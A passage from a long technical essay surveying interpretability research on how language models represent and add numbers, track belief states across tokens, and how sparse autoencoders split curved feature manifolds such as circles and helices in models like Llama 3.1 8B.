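cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Haiku's boundary heads get such products from their queries and keys. In GPT-J, though, the MLPs do most of the computation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication inside them. They also mention an alternative, the "Pizza" algorithm, which other researchers had found in one-layer transformers. The helix for the sum also has less effect on the output in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for the central step's inputs and outputs, but only a hypothesis about how it works.

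### A lookup table for last digits

Lindsey and colleagues started from features. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all of Haiku's layers. This is a relative of the SAE that reproduces the output of a model's MLPs. They then drew attribution graphs of the kind later used to find the line-breaking circuit. For addition, they found features for the approximate size of the numbers and features for their last digits. In one example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a lookup feature activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. If the features for approximate size place the sum of 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, the lookup feature leaves 95 as the only candidate.

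For 7 + 8, the corresponding entry would be "one number ends in 7, the other ends in 8, so the answer ends in 5". This entry is exact and easy to read, but it doesn't cover 6 + 9 or 1 + 4, which also give a final 5 and need their own entries. A complete table has 55 entries if order doesn't matter, and five of them promote a final 5. On the circle, all five pairs reach 180 degrees by the same rule. However, the circle of period 10 doesn't distinguish 7 + 8 from 1 + 4, even though only 7 + 8 carries a one into the tens column. A feature specific to 7 and 8 could signal that carry, whereas the geometric account needs another source for the tens digit.

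An attribution graph describes a replacement model rather than Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing or swapping groups of features in Haiku itself. In their introductory example, Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the lookup account of addition is right, swapping one entry in the table for another should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size.

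It is harder to say how much of Haiku's addition these features explain. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs and say that even the successful ones capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all subjects. The graphs also include error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, they can show what the MLPs do with two last digits but not why the attention heads fetched those digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim is easier to check because their percentages come from many sums in a model that anyone can download.

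### Adding months without turning the month circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's post, tested how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It doesn't rotate around its circle of months, as the circle might suggest, even though half a turn from August also leads to February.

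The researchers searched each layer for a small subspace that would predictably change the answer when they copied its contents from one prompt to another. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after the MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and a subspace for the answer had appeared. The pattern was nearly the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

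They then copied activations between tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", and such transfers succeeded about as often as Llama answers questions about months correctly on its own. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made Llama answer 14. Two questions whose answer was March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers, although a circle of twelve months has only one position for both. When Llama had named the wrong month, the copied activation still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum to a month.

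The researchers found the month circle at the month's own token throughout the network. At the last token, where Llama does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues' interventions may still be sound, since editing the month at its own token would also change the number that enters the sum. But a rotation through 120 degrees describes Llama's answer to "four months later" and not how Llama computes it, which is evidence against inferring a mechanism from the shape of a representation.

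The method is still geometric. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums and recovered circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18. *Algorithms in a real LLM* independently reproduced those six probes. The same circles appeared when Llama added months, weekdays and hours, although none of the periods is 7, 12 or 24. When the researchers moved the activation to a different sum on these circles, Llama named the matching month. They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual radius, which is why Goodfire calls its own story "compelling, but incomplete." The edit shows that later layers use those directions, but because it was so large, it is weaker evidence that the circles determine the answer at their normal size.

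One result supports the circles. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum of 14 from a months question into an ordinary sum, the probability of 114 also rose, and in some transfers it exceeded that of the expected answer. They suggest that Llama never needs a hundreds digit when it adds months. The circles would produce the same effect, because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

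### One mechanism or two

The accounts have more in common than their vocabularies suggest. The small circles fix the last digit, as the lookup features do, while the large circle and the straight line supply the approximate size. The lookup account also offers a way round the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, because a table entry needs only a threshold. Write A and B for the angles of the two numbers on the circle of period 10, and suppose that a neuron computes

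ReLU(cos(A − 252°) + cos(B − 288°) − 1.9)

If the first number ends in 7 and the second in 8, both cosines equal 1 and the neuron's output is 0.1. For any other pair of last digits, the cosines add up to at most 1.81, so the output is zero. This neuron is an entry in a lookup table, and it works by reading positions on a circle. A layer with enough such neurons could build the circle for the sum without multiplying two cosines. This is a constructed example, but it shows that both accounts can be true of one network.

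The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama also fit either description. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, take part in addition across all four tasks. They form one cluster for each period, and each neuron writes to the circle that matches its pattern of activity. A neuron with period 10 that is most active for sums of 5, 15 and 25 could equally well be labeled "the sum ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied much the same models and concluded that they add using a collection of heuristics in specific neurons.

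Disabling parts of a model could still distinguish the two accounts. If Haiku relies on table entries, silencing the entry for 7 and 8 should disrupt 27 + 38 but leave 26 + 39 intact, although both make 65. If a model combines angles with shared machinery, damaging its period-10 neurons should affect both sums. Running both tests on one model would be more informative than the current comparison between Haiku and GPT-J. I can't predict the result with much confidence, but the evidence from Llama, where a few neurons contribute to every sum, looks more like shared machinery than a table with 55 entries.

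*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that different families of models learn almost the same wave-like input vectors for numbers, that researchers can often swap one model's vectors for another's, and that strengthening the waves can reduce arithmetic errors. If we judge a mechanism by what persists across training runs, the waves are therefore strong candidates for being part of it. However, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) proves that sharp peaks in the Fourier transform are necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read off a number's remainder. Whether a model learns readable remainders depends on its data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser. Gemma 2 9B, for example, receives each digit as a separate token, so it must combine the digits before a circle can represent the whole number.

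Neither account fully explains carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that digits anchor the representation while the carry varies continuously around them. In their model, errors occur when internal noise pushes this value across a threshold and produces the wrong carry. This explanation requires a carry that can be nearly one, which a table of last digits can't represent, and a threshold, which a circle alone doesn't provide.

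### Training a model towards the helix

If a helix helps a model to add, giving it one during training should help it learn. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Zhao, November 2026) tested this by adding a second training objective, which pulls the representation of each number towards its own point on a chosen helix. In a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training data, accuracy on unseen sums rose from 18% to 70%. These figures are averages over the whole of training, so they depend on how early the model learns as well as how accurate it ends up. The gain held at every size up to 1.07 billion parameters, and with a fixed amount of data, larger models gained more.

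Zhao also used six such targets at once, for numbers, dimensions and four other concepts. At the largest model size, accuracy rose on all six concepts in every training run, by 49.9 percentage points for numbers, and language modelling did not get worse on average. The model trained with all six targets needed 8% to 30% of the training to match the final accuracy of the best model without them. In a separate test, Zhao fine-tuned a version of OLMo-2-7B that was still learning to add. With the helix, it reached 90% accuracy about five times sooner and finished at 100%, compared with about 95% without it.

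These results show that the geometry is useful to a model that has it, but they can't show that an ordinarily trained model uses a helix to add, since a network may learn quickly from a structure it would never have developed on its own. The claim that ordinarily trained models add this way rests on the interventions in GPT-J and Llama.

Some of the gain may also come from extra information rather than the shape. A target that places 47 between 46 and 48, and at the same angle as 37 and 57 on the circle of period 10, gives the model facts about numbers that it would learn slowly from scarce data. Five of Zhao's six targets also encode the answers to the task. But Zhao found that the technique works best with a regular shape suited to the computation, which suggests that the target's shape matters. The line-breaking experiment by Todd and colleagues separates the effects of information and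 shape less clearly. Their training raised the helix's fit to 0.93, but a fixed linear probe was almost as good a target.

Better representations of numbers don't guarantee better arithmetic. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes models trained with additional objectives for magnitude, digit position and carrying. Linear probes could read remainders of the sum more easily, but the models still had limited ability to give exact answers far outside their training range.

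## Belief states and trajectories: language models as dynamical systems

The curves for character counts and numbers are static. Each point stands for one value, and the explanation concerns where the points lie and how a layer transforms them. A stronger proposal is to explain a language model by how its activations move as it reads, using terms from dynamical systems theory. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with any later inputs, determines what the system will do next. The state space contains all possible states, and a trajectory is the path the state takes through it. A fixed point is a state the system stays in while its input is constant. If the system also returns there after any small push, the fixed point is an attractor.

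### Fixed points in recurrent networks

The approach began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same function F at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the network's internal state and xₜ is the input. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to reverse-engineer a trained network of this kind. They looked for states where the network barely moves. Written for discrete steps, the quantity they minimised is

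q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

A state where q is zero is a fixed point, and one where q is small but nonzero is a slow point, from which the network drifts gradually. Sussillo and Barak used a linear approximation of F near each of these points to find the directions in which a small displacement shrinks or grows.

One of their networks had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. Three signs give eight possible memories, and the researchers found eight attractors, one for each. Saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, lay between the attractors and channelled the state from one memory to another when a pulse arrived. A list of active units could identify the eight memories, but it would not explain why the network holds a memory between pulses or how it switches.

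A transformer has no single step that it repeats in this way, but it has two sequences that can stand in for time. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) use depth, treating the residual stream as a system that evolves from layer to layer. They find that individual units change continuously across layers while the activations accelerate and grow denser. But each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. The next layer may change an activation that the previous one left alone, so the term "fixed point" doesn't strictly apply.

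The other sequence is token position. The same weights apply at every token, but the activation at one token is not the whole state, because attention heads can also read all the earlier activations. Two passages could therefore produce nearly the same activation at the latest token and still lead to different responses to the next word. Dynamical analysis may also suit language models poorly because it is most useful when a simple rule generates complicated behaviour. In a language model, the rule is enormously complicated, and the trajectories may be fairly simple by comparison.

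### Estimating a distribution from numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied motion across tokens in a task where they knew the right answer at every step. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers sampled from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Llama has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could compare its next-token probabilities directly with the true distribution. The two matched after about 100 numbers. That is too few to show a clear bell shape, so the researchers think the model is biased towards normal distributions from the start.

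They call what the model has inferred a belief, which in this literature has the Bayesian sense of a set of probabilities for the possibilities, given the evidence so far. To map Llama's beliefs, they recorded the residual stream at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they kept σ at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve. Varying σ from 20 to 200 with the mean at 500 produced a second curve, perpendicular to the first. Other Llama models and the LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

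Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. Probes for neighbouring means point in similar directions, and a probe that separates 300 from 350 gets worse at separating other neighbouring pairs the further along the curve they are. These probes resemble Haiku's counting features, which also cover a curve by each responding to one stretch of it.

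Mean and spread do not combine as the formula for several manifolds suggests. If each contributed its own point to a sum, researchers could work out the activation for any pair of values from the two curves:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + u(μ) + v(σ)

Here u and v are the displacements along the curves for the mean and the standard deviation. The positions Sarfati and colleagues calculated this way did not match the real ones, so the mean and standard deviation appear to share one curved surface. A dictionary with separate groups of features for the mean and the standard deviation would fail for the same reason, although one with features for particular combinations of the two might not.

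### What happens when the numbers change

The researchers then switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers and kept the standard deviation at 100. The mean of Llama's predictions soon reached 700, but their standard deviation rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations therefore took a detour through a region where the model predicts a wide range of numbers, instead of moving along the curve of means through 400, 500 and 600.

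Sarfati and colleagues compared this path with that of an ideal observer who assumes that every number comes from one unchanging normal distribution. After n₁ numbers from the old distribution and n₂ from the new one, t in total, this observer's estimates are approximately

mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / t

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² n₁n₂ / t²)

After 300 numbers from the new distribution, the observer would still estimate the mean at only 392 and the standard deviation at 196. Llama adapts much faster, so it is not simply averaging everything in its context. But a Bayesian observer who expected occasional abrupt changes would also adapt quickly, so the comparison rules out only one kind of Bayesian inference.

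The paper describes the regions around the two true distributions as attractors. The evidence for attractors is weaker here than in Sussillo and Barak's network, where analysis showed that the state returns after a small push. Llama's estimate stays near 700 while numbers averaging 700 keep arriving, but any sensible running estimate would do the same.

Another experiment suggests that Llama's state includes more than the mean and the spread. When the list alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, Llama's later transitions were faster and more direct than its early ones. The trajectory depended on how often the mean had switched before, even when the current estimate and the kind of numbers that followed were the same. Neither a list of features for the current estimate nor a map with two coordinates would predict this.

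### Editing the estimate

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to move the estimate from 300 to 500 by editing activations. Their straight-line edit added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The mean of the predictions reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide. An edit that followed a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. They found a similar contrast when they steered with the probes' directions, though there the curved path preserved the spread only between 300 and 500.

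The straight edit did not have to fail. Up to a constant, the ideal logit for the number n is

−(n − μ)² / 2σ² = −n² / 2σ² + nμ / σ² − μ² / 2σ²

The last term is the same for every n, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The first term doesn't involve μ, and the middle term is proportional to μ. If Llama's logits followed this formula exactly, the point halfway between the logits for 300 and those for 700 would give a distribution with a mean of 500 and the correct spread. The bend in the curve is therefore a finding about Llama that no one would have expected from the task alone.

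An independent reproduction posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 recovered the curves, the response to the switch, the contrast between the edits, and the failure of the additive formula. It did not match the reported similarity between trained and interpolated probes, even with the original code. An apparent drop in the probes' dimensionality at the last layer also depended on the training method.

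These edits test the shape of the representation but not how the estimate changes as more numbers arrive. The averages came from the last layer, whose output is used directly to predict the next token and is not available to the model when it processes later tokens. To test the dynamical claim, researchers would have to edit the estimate in a middle layer, give the model more numbers, and check whether the estimate follows the path that the map predicts.

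### Deriving the geometry before looking

Sarfati and colleagues discovered their curves by plotting activations. Researchers in computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, instead derive the geometry from the data and then look for it in the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows those probabilities but cannot see the state should assign a probability to each one. This row of probabilities, η, is the belief state. After token x, the observer should update it to

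η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another. The symbol 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The belief updates are literally a dynamical system, because the current belief and the next token determine the next belief.

In one of the paper's examples, the data repeat a three-part pattern: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern and reads "01" can work out that the random bit comes next. An observer who reads "10" should think the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both expect a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, but only the first knows that the token after next will be a 0. The theory therefore implies that a transformer will represent the two situations differently, even though it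 is trained only to predict the next token.

Shai and colleagues tested this on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. The match required activations from all layers together, because the last layer had discarded distinctions no longer needed to predict the next token. For another process, with three hidden states, the theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream recovered the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs with inputs, the recovered points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the pattern.

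These are the clearest predictions in this line of work that a list of active features would not provide. An SAE trained on the same activations might find features that cover the fractal, but the method gives no reason to expect a fractal beforehand.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, also predicted the number of dimensions. They ran five hidden processes and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Each process has a state of three numbers. A joint belief about all five would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular planes. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs less accurate, the transformers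 still used about ten dimensions early in training and more only later.

This result partly supports both accounts. The activation is a sum of separate parts, as in the feature account, but every part is always active, and within a plane, similar directions represent similar predictions. Shai and colleagues argue that this contradicts the assumption behind SAEs that a network would make all its concepts perpendicular if it had enough room.

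Those transformers were trained only on the artificial sequences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes consistently recovered more than the next-token probabilities could explain. In the final third of the layers, replacing the belief state at the last ten letters with a different one shifted the models' predictions towards those the new state implies, while inserting a random belief state did not.

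Edits in early layers often had no lasting effect, because later layers restored the original prediction. Of these results, this one most resembles a state returning to an attractor after a push, though the return happens across layers and not over the course of the text. The models may simply have recomputed the belief from the letters, which the edit had not changed.

Finding belief states in a model can be easier than showing that the model uses them. Balcells and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B most closely, and its predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a simple predictor that sees about the last four letters. They could not establish whether the information beyond the next token, which distinguishes a belief state from a next-token forecast, influences later predictions.

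The theory also explains little about mechanism. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which applies it to interacting agents, notes that reinforcement learning researchers independently arrived at the same idea of a summary of the past that contains just enough information to predict the future. Any optimal predictor needs such a summary, so finding one confirms what the network computes but not how. A transformer could apply the update rule token by token or use attention to reread the context and reach the same belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory also does not predict how a transformer will generalise to sequences held out of training.

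### Emotions in stories

Ordinary text has no known hidden states from which to derive a geometry, so Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used a language model's own ratings. After each sentence of a short story, they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They separately recorded the model's activations as it processed the story without the rating prompts. Linear probes on those activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

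The researchers compressed both the ratings and the activations into low-dimensional maps. Emotions close together on one map tended to be close on the other (correlation 0.92), and the layout resembled the one psychologists get when people rate emotions by pleasantness and intensity. A story traces a path across the map. In one example, the path moves toward the negative region when the hero falls into a hole and comes back when he rescues the creatures trapped there.

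The map also helped predict the side effects of steering. Pushing the model towards sadness raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the size of these effects correlated with distance on the map (r = 0.65). This result is useful, but it depends on the emotions' positions on the map, not on how the story moves between them. The overlap between steering vectors, such as those for sadness and anger, might predict the side effects equally well.

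Bigelow and colleagues can so far only describe the trajectories. They have no counterpart to the update rule for hidden Markov models, so they cannot predict where the next sentence will take the state. A smooth path is also unsurprising for a story whose mood changes gradually. Goodfire acknowledges in *Meandering on Manifolds*, a June 2026 post about the study, that characterising how beliefs update will take more work.

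### Dictionaries with a notion of time

A researcher can plot SAE features from token to token and call the result a trajectory. The objection to doing so is that an ordinary SAE learns its features without regard to the order of the tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this precise. The training loss is a sum of separate terms, one per token. In Bayesian terms, minimising it amounts to assuming that

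P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where zₜ is the list of feature strengths at token t. This treats the features at one token as independent of those at the next, and assumes that the number of active features stays about the same throughout a text. Real activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one, and that the dimensionality of activations grows as a text goes on. The assumption is only a penalty, however. An SAE can still keep a tennis feature active for a whole paragraph if the activations call for it.

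Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the dictionary and changed its training. They reserved 20% of the features for information that should persist, such as the topic, and left the rest for details such as parts of speech. For the persistent group they added a loss that includes the term

−log [exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)]

Here z contains only the persistent features, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the previous-token features of every example in the training batch. The loss is low when a token's persistent features resemble those of the token before it more than those from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could keep these features consistent between adjacent tokens by giving every text the same features.

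In Gemma 2 2B, the persistent features changed less abruptly than the corresponding features of a similar SAE without the extra loss, and both dictionaries explained 75% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers spliced together a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, different features activated for each passage. A few stayed active into later, unrelated passages, perhaps because the model still represented the earlier context. Steering with the persistent features produced more coherent text than steering with ordinary SAE features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by other researchers, applies the method to models trained to reason, because reasoning unfolds over many tokens.

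Temporal SAEs address the complaint that features flicker from token to token by rewarding features for staying the same, but their loss contains no rule for how features should change. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) observes that the dictionary still learns to reconstruct activations one token at a time. What counts as persistent also depends on which tokens the designer chooses to compare. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, the features became better at identifying which passage a token came from and worse at identifying its part of speech.

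The number task would be a good way to compare the two approaches because the true distribution is known throughout. A temporal SAE might represent the switch as one feature turning off and another turning on, but it is unclear whether it would also reveal the temporary widening of Llama's predictions.

Lubana and colleagues propose a larger change called Temporal Feature Analysis. It uses a learned attention mechanism to predict as much of each activation as possible from earlier ones, and applies a sparse dictionary only to the remainder. In their tests, the predictable part followed the events of a story and traced smooth trajectories through user-assistant conversations. The method thus uses discrete features to describe what each token adds and a dense, geometric description for the context carried over from earlier tokens.

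## What sparse autoencoders do to curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Temporal SAEs deal with changes from one token to the next, but a dictionary can also break up a variable within a single activation. Goodfire complains that SAEs do this to manifolds, splitting them into pieces that look unrelated. Researchers have tested this claim most thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B. It is easiest to see why an SAE might split a manifold by looking at a circle, where we can calculate the errors by hand.

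### Covering a circle with features

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and that only one feature may be active at a time. If the nearest feature's direction is an angle δ away from the activation, its best strength is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. With N evenly spaced features, the average squared error is

½ − (N/4π) sin(2π/N)

This is about 0.18 for four features, 0.05 for eight and 0.006 for 24. But if two features can be active at once, four are enough to rebuild the circle exactly. They point in the positive and negative directions along the two axes, and the strengths of the active features are the absolute values of the point's coordinates. Each axis needs two features because strengths can't be negative.

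Since these four features leave no error, only the sparsity penalty can favour adding more. At 45 degrees, two axis features each need a strength of 0.71, which adds up to 1.41, while a single feature pointing straight at that spot would need a strength of 1. The same saving is available around the rest of the circle. If neighbouring pairs of evenly spaced features may be active together, they rebuild the circle exactly for any N from four upwards, and the average sum of their strengths is

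tan(π/N) / (π/N)

The sum is 1.27 for four features, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Adding features therefore always reduces the penalty, but the reductions soon become tiny.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. They consider a single concept whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere, and a dictionary with one feature per axis whose strengths may be negative. Adding any other direction in the same subspace strictly lowers the best achievable loss, provided the penalty is not too large. The penalty shrinks every strength a little, which leaves a small error along each axis. A direction between the axes can reduce several of these errors at once, and this improvement outweighs the penalty for using it.

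The proof covers only SAEs that penalise the sum of strengths, so it doesn't apply to the TopK SAE, which instead keeps the k strongest features for each activation. But a TopK SAE may still benefit from more features, because all the concepts in an activation share the k places. Representing a point on the circle with one of 24 features instead of two of four introduces an error of 0.006 and frees a place for another concept.

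Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that if a shape fills more dimensions than the number of features allowed to be active at once, the number of features needed grows without limit as the maximum permitted error shrinks. With one active feature, halving that error requires about twice as many features for a circle and about four times as many for an ordinary sphere.

Real SAE dictionaries use many features for simple cycles, such as the months of the year. In an SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the 77 features' total activation.

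### The possible cost to rarer features

An SAE has a fixed number of features, so any it uses to represent a curve are unavailable for anything else. To see how serious this could become, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features.

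They then treated training as a problem of dividing N features among many concepts. If concept i appears in a fraction pᵢ of activations and receives nᵢ features, the SAE should minimise

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ is the loss that remains for that concept. A discrete concept needs only one feature, so if all concepts are discrete, an SAE with N features learns the N most common ones. A curve can keep absorbing features, each of which brings a smaller improvement.

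Michaud and colleagues assumed that the i-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of features representing it. When β is less than α, an SAE reduces its loss more by refining common manifolds than by learning rare concepts, and the number of concepts it learns grows more slowly than its size. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, and β was far below α. An SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts because it used the rest of its features on the manifold.

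It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Feature activation frequencies in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, although the splitting of manifolds could distort that estimate. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, which would be low enough for this to happen. But every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre, whereas a real concept can vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, probably because the SAEs had learned one feature for each direction along each axis.

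This result is consistent with Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem, which assumes the strengths are ideal for every input. A real SAE calculates them with a simple encoder, which probably explains the difference. Suppose a feature becomes active when the activation extends more than 0.9 in its direction. The feature covers 26 degrees on either side at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, and it is never active at radius 0.5. A feature with a fixed threshold therefore can't cover the same short arc at every radius. The four axis features need no threshold and give the right coordinates at any radius.

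Michaud and colleagues think the experiment with varying radius is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause runaway growth. They also searched Gemma Scope for crowded features and found few with a very close neighbour. In the SAE they examined in detail, the neighbours of the most crowded features were never active. They still leave open whether manifolds cause runaway growth.

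### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of points on manifolds. They say an SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it to within a small error, and the group has no more features than the manifold's embedding dimension. The same few features then serve as coordinates for the whole manifold.

They contrast capture with two kinds of tiling, in which different features cover different regions. In shattering, the regions barely overlap, and moving along the manifold switches one feature off and the next on. The number of features depends on the manifold's size, not on how many dimensions it occupies. In dilution, several features are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group of features accounts for the whole manifold. On the circle, 24 features that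 each cover a separate arc would be shattering. It would be dilution if each feature were active over a third of the circle, with about eight active at every point.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under three conditions, where k is the manifold's embedding dimension:

- The dictionary already contains k features that together span exactly the subspace the manifold occupies.
- No two features in the dictionary overlap much. The cosine of the angle between them must be smaller in size than 1/(2k − 1).
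- The SAE reconstructs the manifold with little error.

If all three hold, a classical search procedure that replaces the SAE's encoder will capture the manifold, with an error at most proportional to the SAE's own.

These conditions are demanding. Ignoring sign, the largest permitted cosine between two features is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as Haiku's character count. None of the circle dictionaries considered above qualifies, because neighbours in a ring of 24 features have a cosine of 0.97 and features at opposite ends of an axis have a cosine of −1. The search procedure can also use negative strengths, so it needs only two features for a circle. An ordinary SAE can't use negative strengths and needs at least three for a circle centred on the origin, so it can't strictly meet the definition in that case. The theorem shows that capture is possible with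 a suitable dictionary, but not that training will produce one. Dalili and Mahdavi's result suggests that a penalty on the sum of strengths pushes training away from such a dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues next trained SAEs on artificial data built from known manifolds. There were 48 manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled these to the same typical size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs on two million of these activations. The SAEs had 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

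To measure capture, the researchers chose the few features whose directions best covered a manifold and calculated how much of the manifold's variance those features alone could explain. Capture was best when an intermediate number of features could be active at once. When too few could be active, unrelated manifolds shared features and each manifold was split across several groups, while allowing too many left redundant features active at every point.

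The best number of active features depends on the measure. The capture score peaked when about four features could be active, one for each manifold in the sum, but the groups of features belonging to each manifold were clearest at about 8 to 16. Four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, so the higher range is closer to what exact reconstruction would need. The test is easier than a real network in one respect, because all 48 manifolds together occupy only 126 dimensions and would fit in the 128 available without superposition.

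### Years, days and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B using nine variables: colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. To isolate a variable, they usually wrote a sentence and changed only the value, as in "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside." They recorded the activation at the last token. PCA showed smooth shapes, including a loop for the days and a helix for the years. Moving activations between the averages for nearby values changed Llama's answers smoothly, so these shapes affect its output.

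The researchers trained five types of SAE on ordinary text. Besides the standard and TopK designs, they used three others:

- BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number of active features across a batch, so a complicated activation can have more.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must give a reasonable reconstruction without the others.

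The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis used those that explained more than 85% of the variance in Llama's activations.

None of this produced compact capture. The variance explained continued to rise well after the number of features kept for a manifold passed its embedding dimension, and then levelled off. Some of these extra features are unavoidable, since the plus and minus solution already uses two features per dimension. The published curve is an average over all the manifolds and SAE types, so it doesn't show whether some variables came close to capture. Plots of individual features give stronger evidence that the SAEs split the manifolds into pieces.

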